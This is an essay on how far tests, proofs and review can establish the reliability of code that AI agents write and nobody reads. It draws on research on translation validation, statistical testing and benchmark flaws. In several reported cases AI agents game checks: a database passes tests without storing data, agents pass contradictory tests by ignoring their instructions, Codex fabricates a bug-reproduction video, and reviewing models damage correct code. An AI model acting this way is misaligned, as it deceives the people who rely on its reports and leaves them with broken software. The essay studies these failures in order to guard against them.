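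A model also normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different programs. This does harm when the prompt leaves open how the program should behave. If the shop's owner has an agent rebuild the checkout from the same prompt, the €5 may come off before the 10% this time. Randomness alone doesn't make a tool unsafe, since a compiler could safely arrange its instructions at random if every arrangement did the same thing. Removing the randomness wouldn't make a model safe either, because it could return the same wrong program every time.

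Even when a model translates code, which has a definite meaning, from one programming language to another, it can subtly change that meaning. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) attributes this to models learning statistical correspondences between languages. Models do well on common patterns and worse when a correct translation depends on how the program or an outside library behaves.

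#### Checking each translation

The best reply to this argument comes from *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998), which proposes checking each translation a compiler makes instead of proving the compiler correct. Such a proof is extremely hard, and any change to the compiler means redoing it. Under the proposal, an analyser compares the source program with the output after every run. It produces either a proof that the output correctly implements the source, which a very simple checker confirms, or an example of the two behaving differently. The check doesn't depend on how the compiler produced its output, so the compiler could be a language model.

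Pnueli and colleagues' example program takes a number, counts down to one, and then takes another number. Given 3 and then 5, it produces 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The compiler turns it into a loop in C, which passes through states where it has updated only some variables. They therefore compare the programs only at one chosen point in each round of the loop, where the values should correspond. The translation is correct if the original program allows every sequence of values that the C program can produce at that point.

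Doing this automatically required a common mathematical model of both languages, a definition of "correct implementation", a method of proof, an analyser that could find the proof, and the simple checker. This method can't check a program against an English prompt, because a sentence like "Customers may combine vouchers" does not define a set of allowed behaviours to compare the program's behaviour with.

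Pnueli and colleagues could find proofs automatically because they knew exactly how their compiler laid out its code, but they warned that no algorithm could do this for arbitrary pairs of programs. A language model's code has no fixed layout, but language models can now help look for the proofs. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, a system in which a model tries either to prove in Lean that a change made by LLVM preserves a program's meaning or to find a counterexample. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes a network of translations between formal languages in which a model chooses the route, but every step must be checked. The system is itself a test of this idea, because language models wrote all of it and most of the paper, and no human reviewed either for correctness.

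*Djinnlang* (2026) comes closest to making the compiler comparison true. The programmer writes an unambiguous specification in a small language. An ordinary program translates it into Dafny, the language with an automated verifier, leaving blanks for a coding agent to fill with code and proofs. The tool then translates the specification again to rule out tampering by the agent, searches the agent's work for commands that would let it skip a proof, and confirms that every requirement is still there word for word. Finally, Dafny checks the result.

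A team can therefore get the same kind of guarantee from an untrusted model as from a compiler, and a stronger one if the compiler has not been proved correct. But the team needs a precise specification, which can still be wrong. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), for example, reports formal specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. The part of the compiler argument that remains is Dijkstra's point that somebody has to be exact about what the program should do.

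### What only the builders know

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers gain, with the code and documents as by-products. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

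According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that others can't do from its documents alone. They can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with. They can justify why each part is as it is. When somebody wants a change, they can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs. He thought nobody could write rules for this last ability, any more than for recognising a face.

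His main example is a compiler. A group that wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language received the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the original developers. The group proposed several major changes that bypassed facilities already in the compiler, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The original developers saw the problem immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without their help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

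Naur also described a factory monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Other teams had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into difficulties that these programmers cleared up easily.

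He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. By this standard, a program that agents wrote and nobody read may already be dead when it ships. StrongDM's engineers know what their scenarios require, but they have no first-hand knowledge of why the code is structured as it is.

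Naur's two cases are anecdotes from someone who already held the view, and they mostly concern program structure. The extended compiler worked, and Naur doesn't report that it failed more often after ten years of patches. His cases are good evidence that changes by outsiders make a program harder to maintain, but weaker evidence that such changes are unsafe. Good tests can catch a change that breaks an old feature, but they don't stop the program's structure from getting worse.

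#### Ewerlöf's version

Ewerlöf, who has two engineering degrees and builds products with LLMs, applies a similar view to language models in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026). He argues that code is a by-product of getting clear about a problem, and that people can't be responsible for a system they don't understand, because they can't reason about it or repair it when it fails.

He lists four kinds of software that don't strictly require anyone to read the code: personal tools, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results someone can check, and AI used deliberately as a weapon. People who make the first three can tolerate a high risk of failure, and an attacker wants to cause harm. He argues that most software that companies pay engineers to write is different, because mistakes can cost money, kill people or lead to legal trouble.

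The list is probably too short. Stannard's command parser is none of these, yet he has good reasons for rarely reading its code. Ewerlöf also allows that how much time a team should spend understanding its code depends on how many people a failure would affect, whether it could spread, and how quickly somebody would notice it. A team can improve all three without reading the code, for instance by isolating the new component. His argument therefore supports more understanding where a failure would do serious harm and be hard to contain, which is a weaker claim than his headline.

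#### Staff turnover

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who has worked on large systems, thinks Naur was "dead wrong" to say that a new team should throw the old code away and start again. In *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, he points out that big companies often have code that no current employee knows, which can happen when just a few people quit at the wrong time. When Goedecke took over such programs himself, he followed one path through the code from end to end, branched out from there, and made careful changes until he could work effectively.

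Goedecke adds that nobody fully understands a very large system, even when its builders are still around. Naur's factory program had 200,000 lines, while GCC had more than 14 million by 2015. Engineers on such systems work with partial and partly wrong theories, and they give up some understanding whenever they add a library or let a colleague change teams. He thinks language models make it harder to build a detailed theory but quicker to build a partial one.

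Jani Hartikainen answers him in *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026). He takes Naur to mean that nobody can recover the original builders' theory from the code, because the code doesn't record the thinking behind it. Newcomers who figure out a program have built a new theory. This is probably a fair reading of Naur, but with it Hartikainen concedes most of what matters in practice. If newcomers can build a theory good enough to make careful changes, people may later come to understand code that nobody understands today.

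Code whose authors have left still differs somewhat from code nobody has read, because the authors usually understood it and left signs of their thinking in its names, structure and tests. *Holding A Theory*, an essay in the newsletter codepoetics, suggests that a language model has no theory of a program but is remarkably good at following such traces. This helps when an agent takes over code that people wrote carefully, but may help less when the traces come from earlier agents that each extended the program without a theory of it.

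People who work alongside agents may also stop passing on what they know. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who argues that friction used to maintain a team's shared understanding. Anyone who wanted to change a colleague's storage system, for example, had to read the code and ask questions first. Ronacher admits that much of that time was wasted, but he thinks some of it was useful.

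Naur's own remedy was to start afresh, because the new team would gain a theory by solving the problem again. Agents make this far cheaper than it was in 1985, but a team that lets an agent rewrite the program, and doesn't read the result, gains no theory. Rewriting also risks losing what the old program contained. *Let's talk about LLMs* describes how the internet company Cloudflare had models rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites. The rebuilders listed the features they had and brought over the matching tests. They missed a test in the old suite that checked whether a security-relevant component failed safely when part of it was missing. Nobody on the new project knew that this test mattered, and the first public release had security holes.

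The turnover reply shows that reliable software doesn't require a continuous chain of people who understand all of it, but a company may still need someone who understands the part that has just failed. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that understanding people get from reading or supervising a model's code.

### Correctness by construction

People who favour deliberate construction can point to projects where it worked extremely well. *Correctness by construction* (Hall and Chapman, 2002) describes how the British company Praxis Critical Systems built a certification authority for smart cards, which had severe security requirements. Praxis worked out the requirements carefully, wrote a formal specification, prototyped the user interface, made a rigorous design and only then wrote the code. It wrote much of the system in Ada and SPARK, which suit this kind of work because tools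 can check programs in them closely.

The engineers aim to make few mistakes at each stage and to remove them before the next one begins. Hall (2019) writes that people then use testing to confirm that the software works, rather than to debug it. The engineers derive the tests systematically from the specification.

Chapman (2002) reports that the system had 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code after delivery. The project averaged 28 lines of code a day and came with a one-year warranty, according to slides by Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006). Hall's *Correctness by Construction* reports fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines and up to about 30 lines a day for the method in general.

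These are very low defect rates, and the warranty gave Praxis a reason to be careful. But the figures come from the people who developed and sold the method. No second team built the same system another way, so the low rates may be due to unusually good engineers. The figures also count only the defects that somebody found, and they don't measure how often the software fails. Hall himself writes in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* that the benefits can be considerable but don't follow automatically.

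If the 28 lines a day are per person, one engineer would need about 3,600 working days, or some 16 years, to write 100,000 lines. Carlini's agents wrote a compiler of that length in two weeks. The compiler was much less reliable, but the speed gap is so large that few companies would choose the slower method for an ordinary product.

They may not have to choose, because models can also work by construction. The theory behind it, refinement calculus, treats a specification as a program that can't run yet and turns it into code through small steps that each preserve correctness. For the voucher shop, the specification could be "set the total to the right price". The first step replaces this with two cases: if the voucher is valid, set the total to the discounted price, and otherwise set it to the full price. The step is correct if the cases cover every voucher and each gives the right price.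 A later step replaces "set the total to the full price" with a loop that adds up the prices of the items, and a loop invariant justifies this step, as in the binary search.

If $S \sqsubseteq P$ means that $P$ correctly implements $S$, the steps form a chain

$$S \sqsubseteq P_1 \sqsubseteq P_2 \sqsubseteq \dots \sqsubseteq \text{code},$$

and the code at the end correctly implements the specification at the start. As *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) explains, the method works for large programs because one can refine a small piece without re-examining everything around it. The same paper mentions a code generator that has a language model follow these refinement laws.

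Other researchers have language models do the same in neighbouring fields. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) applies the idea to digital circuit design. *Event-B Agent* (2026) has a language model turn written requirements into a formal model, add detail level by level, and revise both the formal model and its proofs when a proof fails. This approach is much closer to what Praxis did than to generating a thousand candidates and keeping one that passes.

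Praxis's record is therefore better evidence for working precisely than for having people do all the work. Code written by a model gives stronger grounds for trust, if a checker verifies each step, than code a programmer writes by hand without any justification. The hardest work to hand over is finding out from the customer what the system should do, which Praxis's engineers had to do before the first formal step. *Event-B Agent* starts from requirements that somebody has already written down.

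## How much reliability can tests establish?

Praxis's engineers used tests to confirm that carefully built software worked. A team that ships unread code relies much more on its tests, because they may be its only evidence of how often the program will fail. Statistics limits how much reliability a given number of successful tests can establish, whether a person or a model wrote the program.

### How many tests it takes

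Suppose a program fails on a share $p$ of the inputs that customers give it. If testers draw $n$ inputs at random from real use, all of them succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. A long run of successes would be very unlikely if $p$ were high, so testers who see one can rule out high values. They usually rule out every value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left, called the 95% upper bound, solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

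$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 35 days |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 95 years |

If the voucher shop's program prices 500 random baskets correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6%. In a shop with 10,000 sales a month, up to 60 customers a month could still pay the wrong price. StrongDM runs thousands of scenarios an hour. At 3,000 an hour, it would need about six weeks without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

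The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. An owner who writes down 500 baskets will choose cases that come to mind, and a programmer may well have thought of the same ones.

The formula also assumes that the program stays the same. It therefore doesn't apply to Stannard's recorded commands, because he changes his parser until it handles them, which fits the program to the sample. Strictly, a team that fixes a bug has a new program and needs a new sample. If agents change the program every day, the team has one day to collect each sample.

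Finally, the oracle has to notice every failure. If it misses a share $m$ of them, the bound rises to

$$\frac{3}{n(1-m)}.$$

A team needs twice as many tests to establish the same reliability if its test oracle misses half of all failures, and ten times as many if the oracle misses 90%.

Engineers often know more about a program than its test results, and a Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge. Someone who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees $n$ tests all succeed, should put the probability that the next $n$ uses all succeed at $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, which is barely more than one half for large $n$. A proof about part of the program, or a long record with a similar one, can justify more confidence, but the additional confidence comes from that evidence and not from the tests.

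### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Designers of such systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets the strictest target for a ten-hour mission fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of over 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

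Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the results doesn't avoid the need for very long tests, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program still failed on 11% of inputs after its second fix, 0.26% after its third and 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target for a flight control system after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

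By Butler and Finelli's figures, programs that receive few inputs need much less testing. If a program receives one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the same target takes 16 days of testing. Plenty of business software is more like this than like a flight control system, but Butler and Finelli warn that deciding whether each answer is right often takes longer than running the program.

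Butler and Finelli also wrote that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of an expensive critical system. A company could now rent enough computers to simulate a million copies of a flight program, which would complete three billion hours in about four months. If none failed, the formula would give an upper bound of one failure in a billion hours. For that bound to apply to real flights, the simulated flights would have to include every dangerous condition that real flights meet, in the right proportions, down to those that arise once in a billion hours. Running the simulation can't show that they do, so their conclusion still holds for aircraft, even though computing time is no longer the obstacle.

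Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the levels of reliability that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

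Most software has far easier targets. A shop that can tolerate one wrong price in 10,000 needs to test 30,000 random baskets, which a computer can do in minutes. For software like this, the hard part is getting a realistic sample and a trustworthy oracle.

### Sampling from real use

Cleanroom, a method that Harlan Mills and his colleagues developed at IBM in the 1980s, addressed the sampling problem by drawing test inputs at random according to how customers would use the program. Programmers wrote the code in small pieces and argued in team reviews that each piece met its specification, but they did not run it themselves. A separate team then ran the program on the random inputs and estimated its reliability from how often it failed.

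The testers need a usage model, which gives the probability of each thing a user might do next. For the voucher shop, a customer looking at a basket might add another item 60% of the time, enter a voucher 15% of the time and pay 25% of the time. A tool uses these probabilities to generate as many shopping sessions as the testers want. The $3/n$ bound applies to these sessions if the probabilities are right, but they can easily be wrong for a new product. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of a medical device for patients, which trained nurses alone can't adequately test.

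A program that works well on average can also serve one group of users badly. If one customer in a thousand enters two vouchers, 30,000 random sessions will include about 30 of them. Even if every session succeeds, the upper bound on the failure rate for those customers is about 10%, compared with one in 10,000 overall. Testers can fix this by generating 30,000 more sessions with two vouchers, if they realise that this group needs separate testing. They can do little like this against attackers, who deliberately look for rare inputs.

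Cleanroom has something in common with both sides of the argument about unread code. Its programmers had to understand and justify what they wrote, as Dijkstra would have wanted, but its release decisions rested on measured behaviour. A team could let agents do the programming and still base its release decisions on measured behaviour. It would have to hide the random test sessions from the agents, for the same reason that StrongDM hides scenarios from its agents.

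### Mistakes that the tests share with the code

Random sampling doesn't help when the code and its tests contain the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misreads the requirement in 5% of tasks. If it also writes the tests, and they repeat the misreading in 60% of those tasks, then 3% of all tasks ship with the wrong behaviour. If the tests come from a source that repeats the misreading in only 5% of those tasks, 0.25% of all tasks ship with the wrong behaviour, a twelfth as many. The rates at which the tests repeat the misreading, 60% and 5%, are the values of $f$ in the false-acceptance formula for this kind of error.

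Engineers have long hoped that different authors would make different mistakes, so designers of critical systems have proposed running three versions of a program, each written by a different team, and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version fails independently on one input in a million, the majority output will be wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. If the failures are not independent, multiplying the failure rates is invalid, and the three versions together may be hardly more reliable than one.

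In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs. They failed together much more often than independent programs would have, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments had similar results, although there was some debate about how credible they were. A plausible explanation for the shared failures is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

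Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can refute independence but can't establish it for very reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. Testers who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at three in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

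Separate versions of a program can help even when they aren't independent, as AlphaCode showed by grouping programs by their outputs. That method works badly when many candidates misread the problem in the same way, since the largest group may then be wrong.

Language models may be more alike than separate teams of programmers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Two models can pick the same wrong option by chance, and answering exam questions differs from writing tests, so this figure can't replace the 60% in the illustration. But these results make it risky to assume that a model from another company will catch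 what the first one missed.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that reviewers who work from the same written requirements and the same picture of the operating environment judge the program against the same premises, regardless of how similar the models are. Adding reviewers increases scrutiny of the program but brings no new evidence that the premises are right. This argument is convincing for a requirement that nobody wrote down, but less so for an ambiguous one, because a reviewing agent can notice that the order of the two vouchers is unclear and ask the owner about it.

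A reviewing model can also damage code if it is free to change it. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them with nothing to check their work against. The models kept reporting bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. They often ended up adding and removing the same changes repeatedly.

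Checks that work in different ways probably offer more protection. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months, an LLM-based system called BigSleep found 45 and a fuzzer called Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. Groß thinks this method of comparison underestimates the overlap, and dedicated experiments put it nearer 60%. By either figure, each tool found many vulnerabilities that the other could not, and he recommends using both.

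### What passing the tests has meant in practice

Benchmarks for coding agents are sets of tasks with tests, so they also provide evidence about how well passing tests shows that code is correct. For a long time the best known was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task gives the agent a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the problem counts as solved if the agent's change passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each task before it was included.

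OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Because the audit focused on tasks the model had struggled with, the share for the whole benchmark could be lower, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of it.

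Most of the faulty tests rejected correct programs. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function named `get_annotation` that was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the description. These faults make a benchmark misleading, but a team using such tests to decide what to ship would only waste some attempts.

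SWE-bench Verified also accepted some wrong programs. Krentsel and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8% of the solutions it counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. Models may also have solved some tasks from memory. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes, which they must have seen in training. Models are much less likely to have memorized a company's private code. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

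Maintainers may reject a program even if it works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review agents' changes that had passed the tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half, after adjusting for how often they also rejected human-written changes that their projects had merged. Some of the rejections concerned style or structure, so this figure is not a failure rate. The agents were from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

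Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark around the standards of open-source maintainers. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers spent about 40 hours on each task defining what they would accept. Cognition reports that FrontierCode's grading wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark OpenAI has recommended. The grading combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes as covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, cleanliness and the project's conventions.

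Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October and made the tasks larger. A solution gets zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning one that would stop a maintainer from merging the solution. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. The score includes partial credit for criteria met, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes. Without scores for human programmers on the same tasks, it is also hard to say how far the best models fall short of ordinary professional work.

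#### The database that stored nothing

Krentsel and colleagues describe a case in which tests failed to catch a broken program. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Its version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer saved the values. The benchmark generated its test data from a starting number in a predictable way, so the program kept only that number and recalculated each value when needed.

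A billion more tests from the same benchmark would have passed too. In terms of the $3/n$ bound, the sample was enormous but came from the wrong distribution, because real users store data that no program can predict. Krentsel and colleagues call this a model gap, where the "model" is the set of conditions assumed in testing. They also identify a requirement gap, since nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever its users give it, and they admit they hadn't thought to state this.

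Unpredictable test values would have ruled out this shortcut. But unless the requirements or tests covered crashes, an agent could still have kept the values only in memory, where a crash would erase them. A human engineer would very probably have rejected both versions without needing a rule, and anyone who read the code would have seen that it saved no data. This is a strong reason to have someone at least skim a program that has suddenly become six times faster.

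#### How often agents pass without doing the task

A few experiments have measured how often agents game tests. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by disregarding the instructions. GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the tasks in one set. The rate fell to nearly zero when the researchers hid the tests, which supports using held-out scenarios.

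In AgentSWE, a study from October 2026, coding systems had to build agents for 25 tasks. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026), they scored above 90 on the examples they could see and averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. Of 50 attempts, 20 scored zero. The gap is partly due to solutions that fitted only the examples, but also to programs that failed to run, so not all of it counts as false acceptance.

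Security repairs can also pass tests without removing the underlying cause of a vulnerability. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, found this in some of the repairs that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made to six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. Few of the repairs closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved.

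The researchers chose contradictory, unusual or very difficult tasks, so these rates are probably much higher than in routine work. Even so, given these rates, passing visible tests can't be treated as a measurement of reliability.

### Better oracles

An engineer can often build a good oracle. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) recommends writing a slow, simple version of an algorithm alongside the fast one and comparing their answers on random inputs. He used random tests with known answers to look for a bug he already knew about in an old version of a popular library that searches text for patterns. Given the text "zabb" and a pattern that should have matched all of it, the library returned only "b". The tests found a different bug first and then the one he was looking for. He calls his argument very weak because he knew what he was looking for, but finding the other bug gives it some support.

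He also thinks anyone who designs a reliable system has a duty to make sure it has an oracle. When a bug gets past the random tests, he treats that as a fault in the tests and improves them before fixing the program. Agents can easily write the slow version, but a person should still read it in case it contains the same misreading.

When a new program replaces an old one, live traffic can supply the test sample and the old program can supply the answers to check against. The new version receives copies of customers' requests, but its output never reaches them, which Krentsel and colleagues call shadow deployment. A shop could run its new checkout this way for 30,000 sales and compare every total with the old checkout's. The sample matches current use exactly, and each difference is a bug in one of the versions or a change the owner wanted. This method can't check new features, because the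 old version has no output to compare with theirs.

#### Properties that agents work out for themselves

Working out good properties for property-based tests used to take human effort. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that works them out from a program's code and documentation. The agent writes and runs the tests, then assesses whether a failure reveals a real bug or a bad test, and whether a success is meaningful. In one run, the agent found that it had wrapped a whole test in code that hid errors. When it removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

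*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes running an agent on more than 100 popular Python packages, which produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and found that 56% were valid and 32% were both valid and worth reporting. They then had a model rank all the reports. Of the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were both valid and worth reporting. One bug was in NumPy, which much of scientific computing relies on. A function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones, and NumPy's maintainers accepted the researchers' fix.

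Another report shows a limit of this approach. The agent found that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendars. Only they could say which property was right. People had written the names and documentation in these packages, which gave the agent independent evidence of the intended behaviour. If one agent writes both a program and its documentation, another agent that derives properties from them may repeat the first agent's misunderstanding of what the program should do.

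Telling an agent to use a good technique does much less. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for the Zstd compression format under 26 instructions, including ones to use property-based testing, mutation testing and several formal methods. He ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort settings and counted how often the program passed every hidden test. None of the instructions did dramatically better than the others, and agents given no extra instruction scored well above average. Agents mostly used the techniques superficially, proving irrelevant properties or testing trivial ones with random inputs.

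Mutation testing could have exposed one of the weak tests. Zstd has a feature that uses four streams of data, and some agents tested it with four identical streams, so the test would pass even if the program mixed up two of them. If a mutation tool swapped two streams in the program, the test would still pass, revealing the gap. The agents in Luu's trial gained little from being told to use mutation testing, so a team that wants its benefit should probably have the harness run the tool and reject any change whose tests let too many altered programs through.

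Agents can also produce misleading evidence that a test has worked. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, a programmer asked Codex for a video showing that it had reproduced a bug. The video was convincing, but Codex had made it in an artificial browser environment built to show the bug. He discovered this only when he tried the real program. Willison accepts a recording as evidence of a manual test, but the recording is therefore stronger evidence if the harness or a person makes it rather than the agent.

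#### Logic bugs

Logic bugs are the hardest failures for an automatic oracle to detect, because the program keeps running while breaking an unstated rule about how it should work, like the voucher that takes off 11% instead of 10%. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) tested four ways of using language models to find both known and new logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

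That is encouraging for small teams, which may not need elaborate tooling to look for these bugs. It also fits Luu's finding that extra instructions about technique helped little. But finding many bugs doesn't show how many remain. Researchers can use known bugs to measure the share that a method misses, which is the $m$ in the formula above. This estimate is likely to be too low, since undiscovered bugs are probably harder to find than known ones.

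### A result that would settle the question

Researchers could compare the bound with failure rates after release. They might take 100 programs that agents wrote and nobody read, each of which had passed 30,000 random uses without a failure. They would then follow each program, unchanged, through a million real uses, with independent auditors looking for silent errors as well as complaints. If the bound holds, at most about five of the programs should fail more often than once in 10,000 uses. A count of 20 or 30 would mean that the samples were unrealistic or the oracles were missing failures, and that more tests of the same kind would not help. The auditors could also record how many failures came from a misreading that the tests had repeated, which would replace the illustrative 60% with a measured rate.

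## Does a proof cover the real program and the real intention?

A proof covers every input that its specification describes, but it shows only that a theorem follows from certain definitions. The specification may differ from what people want, the formal model of the program may differ from the program that runs, and the software that checks the proof or runs the program may have bugs. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to guarantee that the running program does what people want.

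Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, described in a post how he had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's code libraries, mostly in Lean, and got 16 bug-fixing changes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. If an LLM writes the specification, the formal model and the proof, and nobody reviews the specification or the model, either can be wrong and the checker will still accept the proof.

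### Specifications that ask for too little

Suppose a team wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output $b$ must be in order, so $b_i \le b_j$ whenever $i \le j$. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that this program meets the specification.

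The team forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. That condition is also easy to get wrong. For the input 3, 1, 3, the table shows which of five possible outputs satisfy each of three versions of the missing condition.

| Output | In order | Same length as the input | Same set of values | Each value as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | No | No |
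| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the version in the last column excludes all four wrong outputs. Together with the ordering condition, it permits exactly one output for any list of numbers. But if a shop sorts its orders by date, the specification doesn't determine which of two orders from the same day comes first.

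A specification can also be empty because nothing satisfies its assumptions. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced an error into a correct piece of reasoning, so that it read "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$". The right answer is $9 \times 5 = 45$. They gave the altered step to Kimina, a language model fine-tuned to translate mathematics into Lean, and Kimina declared $x$ to be a natural number. But $3^1$ is 3 and $3^2$ is 9, so no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. The theorem is therefore true only because its assumption is never met, and Lean accepts a proof of it. When the step contained the right answer, Kimina correctly declared $x$ to be a real number.

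The same thing can happen in the voucher shop. Suppose one line of a precondition requires the voucher to expire after today, and another mistakenly requires it to have expired already. No voucher meets both conditions, so an agent could prove that any program handles such vouchers correctly.

Cornish and colleagues measured how often translation hides an error in this way. They made a subtly wrong version of each of 12,784 reasoning steps, had eight language models translate both versions into Lean, and then tried to prove or refute the results. If the translation of a wrong step could be proved, the translator had changed the step's meaning. All four fine-tuned translators often changed the meaning of wrong steps, and the one best at translating correct steps did so most. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so much less.

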